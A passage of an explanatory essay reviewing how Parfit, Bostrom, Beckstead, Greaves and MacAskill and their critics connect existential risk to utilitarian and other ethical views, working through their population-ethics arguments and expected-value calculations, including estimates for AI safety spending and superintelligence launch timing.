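# The texts that link existential risk to utilitarian ethics: Parfit, Bostrom, Beckstead, Greaves and MacAskill

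## 1984: Parfit on why total extinction is far worse than near-extinction

An existential risk is a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out early or permanently and drastically lose its potential. People who treat such risks as a top moral priority usually cite five works: Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Nick Bostrom's papers of 2003 and 2013, Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis (2013), and "The Case for Strong Longtermism" by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2019, published in 2025). Critics often read all five as making one utilitarian argument, that extinction is terrible because it prevents an enormous amount of future happiness. Some add that worry about advanced AI depends on the same argument and is unfounded if the argument fails. Whether these critics are right depends on which premises each author needs and which the author adopts only for simplicity.

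### Two futures, ranked two ways

Suppose that ten people live in a village and that nobody else exists. In the Short future they have no children, and each of them has a life with a well-being of 10. In the Long future they have twenty children, at some cost to themselves: the ten parents have lives at 9 and the twenty children have lives at 8. (Zero marks the point below which a life is not worth living.)

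An axiology is a theory of which of these outcomes is better, not of what the villagers ought to do. On the total view, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of well-being. Short contains 100 and Long contains 90 + 160 = 250, so Long is much better. Adding up well-being across people is called aggregation, and it means that two lives at 8 count exactly twice as much as one. Total utilitarians accept the total view and also hold that we ought to bring about the best outcome.

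On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Short is not worse for the parents or for the twenty children, who never exist in Short. Long is worse for ten people, so Short is better on this view.

If the villagers do not know which future a plan will lead to, they can work out its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. If Short and Long are equally likely, the plan has an expected value of 175 on the total view.

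### Three outcomes

Parfit's comparison, which Bostrom later quoted, comes on the last two pages of his main text. He asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is obviously worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which difference is greater. He thinks most people would say the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believes the difference between that war and extinction is "very much greater".

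If only deaths count, Parfit is plainly wrong. In a population of five billion, a war that kills 99 per cent of people kills 4.95 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 50 million more. The step from peace to near-extinction is therefore ninety-nine times as large as the step from near-extinction to extinction.

Parfit's argument rests on how much of human history may lie ahead. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so if humanity survives, everything so far may be a tiny fraction of civilised history. If that possible history were compressed into a day, the part already over would last a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, if civilisation began five thousand years ago). Fifty million survivors might need ten thousand years to recover, but that is one hundred-thousandth of the time available, whereas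 a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to recover.

The argument assumes that the survivors would rebuild and that what they built would be worth having. Parfit compares outcomes without assigning probabilities, and he does not ask how likely a nuclear war is or how much anyone should sacrifice to make one less likely.

He then names "two very different groups of people" who would share his view, both because of the billion years. The first group is classical utilitarians, who think extinction is bad because a huge amount of possible happiness would be lost. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, held that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. The second group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called ideal goods: the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. For them,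 extinction is extremely bad because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries.

Parfit gives more space to the ideal goods than to the sum of happiness. The particular achievement he has in mind is progress in ethics, and the section is about whether such progress is possible. He argues that non-religious ethics, which many people have studied systematically only since about 1960, is the youngest and least advanced of the sciences, and so has the most room for progress. He ends the book by saying that high hopes for it are not irrational.

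So the argument does not depend on utilitarianism, but it does depend on a claim both groups accept, that a loss can make an outcome worse even if nobody is around to suffer it. Someone who counts only what is bad for people who exist at some time would count 50 million more deaths in the total war and agree with the majority.

### What the rest of the book rules out

Parfit had spent the last part of the book arguing against that restriction. His main argument is the non-identity problem. If your parents had conceived a child a month later than they did, the child would have been somebody else. Large policies change who has children with whom and when, so that after a few centuries they lead to entirely different people. Now suppose that a society uses up its resources, and that people three centuries later have a lower quality of life than it could have left behind. Their lives are still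 worth living, and under the thriftier policy they would never have existed. The choice is worse for none of them. Parfit thinks the objection to it is just as strong as it would have been if the same people had existed either way, and so the objection cannot be that the policy harms someone. (Beckstead's arguments against person-affecting views belong to a later stage of the story.)

The total view is the obvious replacement, but Parfit resists it because it implies what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, on which, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members had lives barely worth living. In the village, a thousand people at 0.3 would have a higher total than the Long future, 300 to 250. Parfit compares this to finding the greatest mass of milk in a heap of bottles that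 each hold a single drop. He also tries returning to benefits for people and allowing that starting a good life benefits the person who lives it, but if the aim is the greatest total benefit, the Repugnant Conclusion follows again.

Parfit thinks it is no better to care only about average well-being. On that view, a history in which Adam and Eve have superb lives and no descendants would be better than one in which millions have lives almost as good.

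On a compromise view, extra happy lives have value, but within any one period this value has an upper limit. Parfit rejects this view as well, because he cannot believe in a similar limit on the badness of suffering. In an enormous population, one person in every ten billion might have a wretched life while nearly all the others flourish. If only the good is capped, a large enough population of this kind is bad overall when everyone lives in the same century, but very good when the same lives are spread over many centuries. Parfit calls this the Absurd Conclusion.

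Dropping the cap matters less for extinction than one might expect, because a cap *per period* lets each future century add value up to its own limit, and a billion years contain ten million centuries. Someone who kept the cap could still agree with Parfit about the three outcomes, as long as no century became so crowded that its suffering outweighed the capped value.

Parfit was looking for a theory, which he called Theory X, that would deal with the non-identity problem without implying either the Repugnant Conclusion or the Absurd Conclusion. It also had to resolve the Mere Addition Paradox, in which a series of steps that each look like improvements leads from an excellent world to a vast one where people's lives are much worse. He wrote, "I failed to find a theory that can meet these four requirements."

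It is therefore a mistake to read Parfit as deriving the badness of extinction from total utilitarianism. Some sixty pages earlier, he had given strong grounds for resisting its account of which outcomes are better. Elsewhere in the book he argues that his view of personal identity makes utilitarianism *less implausible* than most people think, but adds that this does not show we should accept it. Like utilitarians, he wants an impersonal principle, one about the quality and quantity of lives rather than about who gains or loses by our acts. He concedes that, without Theory X, his results undermine our beliefs about our obligations to future generations, presumably including his own confident belief about extinction, which still needs a theory to support it.

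### Explanations that do not add up future happiness

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and early. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, uses this fact to show that extinction is special because it leaves no one to outlive those who die. Mogensen discusses two main answers to why this matters so much. The first, which Mogensen attributes to Parfit and Bostrom among others, is that the future could hold a great many flourishing lives, though this is only the utilitarian half of Parfit's passage. The second is that we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity.

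Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, develops this second answer. Humanity has final value, i.e. value for its own sake, and trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value. This explains why the step between Parfit's two wars is special, since humanity survives the 99 per cent war, though badly damaged, but not the total war. It does not explain the size of the step. Frick expressly leaves open how weighty the reasons to sustain humanity are, and it is hard to see what the billion years add on his account, since the same thing perishes whether it had a thousand years left or a billion. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that the concept of humanity is more slippery than it looks, and that whether and how we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we mean by it. If the valuable thing is a civilisation and not a biological species, the 99 per cent war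 may already have destroyed it.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, starts from what people already care about. He finds four kinds of reason to want the chain of generations to continue:

- Interest: much of what we do, such as medical research, would lose its point if nobody came after us.
- Love: many people love humanity and would grieve at its end.
- Valuation: singing, friendship and jokes would disappear along with us.
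- Reciprocity: later people depend on us, and the value of our lives depends on them.

All four reasons apply far more strongly to the total war than to the 99 per cent war, which leaves survivors to sing and continue the research. But again, they don't establish how much worse the total war would be. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in their review *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, suggest that Scheffler may be committed to the view that the number of people doesn't matter as long as they flourish. They count it in his favour that his reasons hold whether or not anyone solves the population puzzles. They also think that non-moral reasons like these are relatively trivial beside moral ones, and easily defeated.

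Greaves, in her review *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, doubts that Scheffler departs from the utilitarian account. She states that account with numbers Parfit never used. Her fairly conservative estimate is that there will be 10^16 future people in expectation if humanity does not go extinct prematurely. Raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent then means losing about a billion lives in expectation, which she compares to an event that wipes out a tenth of the population throughout the next century. Given these stakes, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to protect the future because doing so makes one's own life more valuable. Scheffler rejects that reading of his view. Greaves replies that if our projects matter because future people matter, then his reasons stem from "broadly utilitarian" facts about value.

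The last step seems too quick. Her argument does show that Scheffler needs some claim about which futures are better, and Meijers and Wolters agree that he relies on one. But they describe it as a minimal, *non-utilitarian* axiology, and Parfit's believers in ideal goods have another. All of them can accept that future generations matter. Greaves is more convincing when she notes that even her own account concerns value first, and that moving from value to duty is optional.

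Other philosophers reject Parfit's verdict, or at least the reason utilitarians give for it. Finneron-Burns, in a separate 2017 article, approaches extinction as a contractualist, for whom an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four complaints against extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. On her view both of Parfit's wars are terribly wrong, but the total war differs mainly in killing 50 million more people, and causing extinction would wrong nobody if it caused no pain, death or distress. This does not strictly contradict Parfit, who was asking which outcome is *worse*, but her theory cannot reproduce the gap he saw between the two wars as a difference in wrongness.

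Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns and Frick assume that merely possible people have no claim to come into existence. Neither moral theory, they argue, implies this. If they are right, a contractualist could consider complaints on behalf of people who would never be born, and the billion years would count after all.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, gives a reason for excluding those complaints. She is responding to Jeff McMahan, who thinks extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. McMahan relies on Jonathan Glover's case in which everyone takes a pill that makes their own life go as well as possible but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, the pill raises the wellbeing of everyone now alive from 8 to 10, but a great many future people who would have had a wellbeing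 of 10 never exist. McMahan judges this outcome worse even though it is better for everyone alive, so he concludes that the people who never exist must matter for their own sakes.

Roberts grants that people who would never exist because of extinction matter, and even that existence would have benefited them, but she denies that all their losses count. On her "loss distinction thesis", a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome. An injury to a child hit by a car therefore counts, but the missed life of a child who was never conceived doesn't. Parents need not have children, but they must treat the ones they have well. On this view extinction is, other things equal, neither better nor worse than survival (provided no available alternative would be better still for the additional people). A war that kills everyone is then worse than one that kills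 99% only because of the further deaths, so most people are right that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars.

The thesis has trouble with futures that contain some misery, as any real future would. McMahan imagines settling a distant planet where very many people would live at a welfare level of 10 and far fewer at −10. If the happy lives count for nothing, it seems we must leave the planet empty. Roberts answers that settling it is permissible, because each possible person has excellent odds of a good life. But she accepts that the settled planet is a worse outcome than the empty one. In Parfit's case, this implies that the generations after a 99 per cent war would, taken by themselves, make the world worse, even if nearly all of them lived very well. Parfit's capped view similarly implied that it could be better if there were no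 future people, and he treated this as a reason to abandon the view.

McMahan admits that his position faces a dilemma. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, then the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe, but if it is strong, people ought to have children far more often than most will accept. Frick and Scheffler avoid this dilemma, since one can want humanity to last without wanting as many humans as possible. For the same reason, they cannot use the number of future lives to explain why total extinction would be so much worse than near-extinction.

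## 2003 and 2013: Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk first

Parfit had considered how many years life on Earth might still have. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses the number of stars in the nearby galaxies to estimate how many lives humanity loses for every century it delays settling them. He then argues that utilitarians should respond with caution rather than haste.

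The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom takes from the technical literature an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. So the supercluster could run

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

simulated human minds at once. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom gives a biological estimate: 10^10 people around each star, or 10^23 in all. A century has about three billion seconds, so even this lower figure means losing more than ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay. He adds that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

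### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care far more about whether humanity ever settles the stars than about how soon it does. Speed seems urgent too, because by his estimate ten trillion more people would get to live if the technology arrived one second sooner, and no charity could do as much good.

Suppose the settled galaxies would support life at a steady rate for a billion years. A delay of one year then loses a billionth of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. Galaxies last for *billions* of years, so Bostrom says that one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. The number of people per star doesn't affect this comparison. The 10^38 figure matters only when a utilitarian compares reducing existential risk with something else, such as treating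 malaria.

Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarianism makes reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He does not argue that the theory is true.

Bostrom is fairly explicit about his argument's assumptions. Future lives must be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because people commonly suppose that most present lives are. Value must add up across people, and a good life must not count for less merely because it comes later (no pure time preference). The argument does not require any particular account of what makes a life good, and he mentions noble character and aesthetic appreciation as well as happiness.

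Bostrom then relaxes two of these conditions. Value need not add up perfectly, as long as a significant component of it does. Diversity, for instance, might be a good that grows more slowly as the population grows. He also thinks the conclusion can survive "some degree" of discounting. This is plausible for the size of the loss, since 10^38 lives a century would still be an enormous number after heavy discounting, but less plausible for the comparison of safety with speed. With a pure time preference of just 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay loses about 1 per cent of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of roughly ten years instead of ten million.

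### What people now alive should want

Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, on which extinction would be bad because it would cut short the lives of the six billion people alive in 2003, by perhaps 40 years each. He places this harm in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, as very important but not enough to settle what a utilitarian who holds this view should work on.

The answer changes for a person-affecting utilitarian if some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent, given how badly people forecast technology. If extra years and greater mental powers do not quickly lose their value, even a 1 per cent chance of living for billions of subjective years is worth a great deal. Extinction would destroy that chance, but so would a long delay, because everyone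 now alive would die of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh safety against speed when the two conflict, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this weighing for AI that could transform medicine. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and a launch kills everyone with probability x, launching increases life expectancy when

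(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 per cent.

Waiting is usually better than launching at once if the risk is high and safety research is reducing it, but about 2.5 per cent of people die each year in the meantime. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, Bostrom's formula gives an ideal delay of about eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent, and a little over nine years for one of 50 per cent. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to just under 19 per cent, because after that another year of research would save fewer people than would die during it.

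In Bostrom's analysis, discounting later years of life generally lengthens the delay, though it can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better than life now. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. This favours a pause of months or a few years at that point, and he sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

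Bostrom's 2026 paper does not contradict his 2003 paper. It leaves the impersonal perspective for future work, and cites the 2003 paper for the point that very long delays can be best from that perspective. It puts numbers on the choice he described in 2003, now assuming only better medicine rather than settled galaxies. But the acceptable delay depends heavily on whether possible people count. In the simple version of the 2026 model, when the risk is already low, reducing it by one percentage point adds 14 years of life expectancy, and each year of delay removes about 34. That reduction therefore justifies a delay of about five months, whereas in the 2003 paper it justified a delay of over ten million years for a total utilitarian.

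Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, regards Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In his post introducing the paper, Bostrom warns that factors he does not cover would matter to an overall verdict. In the online discussion, a reply defending the paper describes the person-affecting view as possibly one "caucus" in a moral parliament, worth studying separately even if it should not decide alone.

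Letting it decide alone raises a further problem. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected *fraction* of people who die. Under the simple model, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would then be worthwhile if the remaining 4 per cent went on to live for 1,400 years, since that averages 56 years per person. Few people who care about those now alive would accept this, so the 97 per cent threshold depends on adding up life-years across people as much as on leaving out future generations.

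### The 2013 paper

The argument of 2003 was mainly for utilitarians. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, addresses a wider audience and claims that "many theories of value" give even small reductions in existential risk enormous expected value. He defines existential risk as in the first section, and sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, the point at which humanity has nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible:

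- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for ever.

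Three of these classes leave survivors. Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of people would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt. The classification also depends on values, because judging whether a surviving civilisation is dismally flawed requires a view of what a good one is.

To show how much is at stake, Bostrom adopts a utilitarian perspective and some simplifying assumptions. A population of a billion people on Earth for a billion years would make 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, which Bostrom expresses as at least a hundred times a million lives.

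His second example goes wrong. If humanity settles space and most minds run on computers, he puts the potential at 10^52 lives or more, and he gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. The reduction in risk is now one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. The product is

10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30.

Bostrom writes that the reduction is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10^20. He has understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. This does not affect his conclusion, as either number is far larger than the present population of the Earth. (Whether anyone should act on such a tiny probability is the problem of fanaticism, which belongs with the later texts.)

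From these sums Bostrom draws a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he calls it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", because there are other moral ends. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Since some risk of extinction always remains, following maximin would mean planning as if extinction were coming and enjoying ourselves while we can.

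He then offers reasons that do not depend on utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project, including the search for knowledge and for a more just society, to which we owe some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically limit it. We may also have a duty as custodians to pass on what earlier generations left us. Many living people strongly want humanity to continue, so a catastrophe would frustrate their preferences. Like the reasons that Frick and Scheffler give, these are grounds for thinking a catastrophe would be very bad, but they do not establish that reducing the risk by 10^-8 is worth 10^8 lives. The case for putting existential risk above everything else an altruist might do therefore has to rest mostly on the calculations.

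Bostrom also argues from moral uncertainty, which does not require anyone to know what is valuable. We may be badly confused about what a good future would contain. If so, we should keep our options open so that wiser descendants can work out what to aim for and pursue it. An existential catastrophe would remove those options. The argument assumes that our descendants will probably become wiser and that they will act on what they learn.

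### If the risk never falls

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written a series of criticisms of this literature, grants Bostrom the total view and disputes the multiplication. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value v, that the chance of extinction in every century is r, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

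v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If humanity gets through the present century, it has that century's v plus a future that is again worth v(1 − r)/r, and together these come to v/r. Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of *this* century's risk and leaves later risk as it was. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk gains the same amount whatever the level of risk. If the risk is 20 per cent, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting v/r, which is then 5v. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it adds only one point, but v/r is then 50v. The gain in both cases is half a century's worth of value, and removing this century's risk entirely would gain no more than one century's worth.

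This greatly lowers the result of Bostrom's first calculation. With a billion people living for a hundred years each, v is a billion lives. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 saves 10^-8 × 5 billion = 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's 100 million.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, attributes the gap to Bostrom's use of *cumulative* risk. Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 applies to the risk over the whole billion years, so his sum is correct but misleading. To have even one chance in 10^8 of surviving those ten million centuries at a constant risk, humanity needs a risk of less than two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. We may be able to lower the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but it is doubtful that we can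 lower it by many orders of magnitude a million centuries from now.

Thorstad allows for the possibility that later centuries will be better than ours because more people will live in them. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.5v when r is 20 per cent. If it grows with the square of the distance, the gain is 4.5v. If value is constant, even removing a tenth of the risk in *every* century gains only five-ninths of v.

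A fall in risk would restore Bostrom's totals. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon drop permanently to a very low level. If risk stays at 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160v. If the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth 3v, because humanity will probably not survive until the safe period.

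Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. He thinks that writers who expect humanity to become wiser give too little detail. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that this model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that most worry people come from new technology. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

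His critics begin with that omission. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that very advanced AI might reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing for billions of years, and that we cannot dismiss this possibility. Even if there is a one in ten chance that such safety is possible, and a one in ten chance that nothing else kills us first, the value of reducing risk falls by a factor of 100, which makes little difference to a number like 10^52. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability.

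The reply seems right about expected value. If Bostrom's Earth-bound future has a risk of 20 per cent in each of the first two centuries, and a 1 per cent chance that the risk then disappears for the rest of the billion years, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 saves about 800,000 lives in expectation. That is far below 100 million but far above 50, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance. Thorstad has therefore shown that Bostrom's conclusion needs a premise about future risk that Bostrom's multiplication leaves out, but not that the conclusion is false. As one commenter on the post points out, people who do not expect superintelligence have less reason to accept that premise.

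### Near-worthless or near-best

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), MacAskill and Assadi accept that the far future matters enormously but reject maxipok. They split the value of an action into two parts. One comes from changing the *probability* of an existential catastrophe, and the other from changing how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe. Following maxipok means attending only to the first.

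They illustrate the danger with a world government that could stop terrorists from using biological weapons to kill everyone. It would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

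Cases like this would not arise if every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and nothing we did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom had already written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios are either very good or very bad, and had suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best path.

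MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they would. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. They also consider the view that value has an upper limit which any decent civilisation would nearly reach. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, yet high enough that we have not already done so. Even if goodness has a limit, badness does not seem to have one, so very bad futures could still differ greatly in value. The best use of resources might also be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, which would make every future without it nearly worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups might divide up space and only some might use their share in the best way. The total value could then fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum.

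All this matters in practice mainly if events other than catastrophes can have lasting effects, as MacAskill and Assadi believe. They think that people could use advanced AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that whoever first settles a star system might be able to defend it forever. In their view, values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

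Some readers of the online summary, *Against Maxipok*, thought that it set up too easy a target. One commenter objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other heuristics, which a single counterexample cannot settle. The same commenter suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which *most* permanent arrangements that would lead us away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of those futures' value. Such arrangements would be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would mean trying to prevent them. Another commenter thought that rival governments could more easily agree not to end the world than on which values to make permanent.

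These replies make maxipok easier to defend as a practical guide, and Bostrom never claimed it was more than a rule of thumb. But the replies do not help with the world government case, where a smaller loss is permanent and the rule gives the wrong answer.

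## 2013 to 2025: Beckstead, Greaves and MacAskill widen the argument

The complaint that maxipok overlooks smaller permanent losses is as old as Bostrom's 2013 paper. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, made it in a doctoral thesis that asks how little a person has to assume in order to put the far future first. The thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. The argument for it has five steps:

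1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would change its path by more than a ridiculously small amount. (Making the future one millionth better is enough.)
4. If the future is that valuable and we can change its path that much, then doing what is best for the path matters most.
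5. So doing what is best for the path matters most.

To estimate the value of the future, Beckstead divides history into long periods, such as centuries, and adds up their values. This takes four premises:

- Period Independence: by and large, what a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens.
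- Temporal Impartiality: the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs.
- Risk Neutrality: the value of an uncertain prospect is its expected value.

Total utilitarians accept all four, but other people can too, because the four don't require the value of a century to be the sum of the well-being in it. Someone could care about equality or achievement within each century, or keep Parfit's cap on the value of extra lives within a period. They could also hold that a life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some positive threshold, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

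Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of settling space and lasting 100 trillion years. Together these give 10 billion expected years. Cutting existential risk by one in a million then adds 10,000 years, or a hundred centuries like ours, while making the present century go twice as well adds the equivalent of one century. The calculation works only if later risk is low, which is the premise Thorstad found missing in Bostrom. Beckstead argues for it on the ground that a single disaster is much less likely to destroy a civilisation spread over many planets.

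### Why trajectories, and what the premises exclude

Reducing existential risk scores highly in this calculation because it improves the whole future by some fraction. Beckstead points out that a lasting change in values or political systems could do the same, perhaps making the future a hundredth or a thousandth better without preventing any catastrophe. Such a trajectory change would achieve less than preventing extinction but might be much easier to bring about, so he sees no clear reason to concentrate on existential risks alone. He leaves open whether the best methods are narrow, like tracking asteroids, or broad, like improving education.

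Additionality excludes strict person-affecting views. Beckstead's most telling case resembles McMahan's distant planet and challenges views that count miserable extra lives but not happy ones. On these views, extinction would be better than a future in which nearly everyone has an excellent life but a very small percentage have a disease that makes life not worth living. Roberts accepts much the same implication, so the case does not refute her. A moderate view that gives extra people 1 per cent of the usual weight avoids this implication, but still makes the far future very important.

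Period Independence rules out a cap on the value of history as a whole. Beckstead imagines that our descendants have flourished for 100 trillion years and then discover that they could flourish for another 10^80 years. If they have already reached the cap, the extra time is worth almost nothing, which he finds very hard to believe. If they have not reached it, the cap is too high to affect our decisions today.

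Beckstead asks only how good it would be to shape the far future. He sets aside how much the present generation must sacrifice for it and how it weighs against justice or special obligations. He does not have great confidence in his thesis, but he thinks it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

### What a hundred dollars buys

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state a more exact thesis in *The case for strong longtermism* and support it with cost-effectiveness estimates. Axiological strong longtermism says that, in the most important decisions today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins about a century from now. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause,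 and which career a person should choose.

Greaves and MacAskill need to find only one option whose far-future benefits are many times greater than the best near-future benefits available. Their near-future standard is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then use three estimates of the expected number of future people. The main one is 10^24, which they consider a minimum for any reasonable estimate. The second is 10^18. The lowest, 10^14, assumes ten billion people a century for a million years, with no chance of space settlement or conscious computers.

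| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI safety beats bednets, with pandemic preparedness just behind them. (NASA's asteroid survey, which cost $71 million up to 2012, scores 0.05, but it cannot be funded again.) Anyone who wants the conclusion without counting on space settlement or digital minds therefore has to rely on the AI figure, which has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse within a century, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending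 would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. That makes a reduction of one in 100,000 for $1 billion, or 10^-12 for $100.

They also describe how the argument could fail. If there will be only 10^14 future people, the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001 per cent of that chance, then $100 saves 0.001 lives. They call this combination unreasonable but admit that the matter is contentious. The argument fails only if such low estimates are combined, since $100 would still save one life if only the risk were lowered, and 0.1 lives if only the effect of the money were.

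Greaves and MacAskill rely on evidence from 2021 or earlier. They cite a survey published in 2018 in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 per cent. They describe Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation focused on AI safety, spending under $30 million a year, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as small. The field and its funding have grown a great deal since then. This growth affects their argument because they consider neglect crucial to it, and they aren't sure the argument would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

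### Premises that can go, and one that can't

Greaves and MacAskill assume total utilitarianism and use expected value for simplicity, but they consider neither essential to their argument. They think risk aversion strengthens the case, since the projects in question prevent catastrophes.

The absence of pure time preference is "near-essential". Ten billion people a century is 10^8 a year. If well-being counts for 1 per cent less with each year of delay, an endless series of such years is worth only

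10^8 ÷ 0.01 = 10^10 lives,

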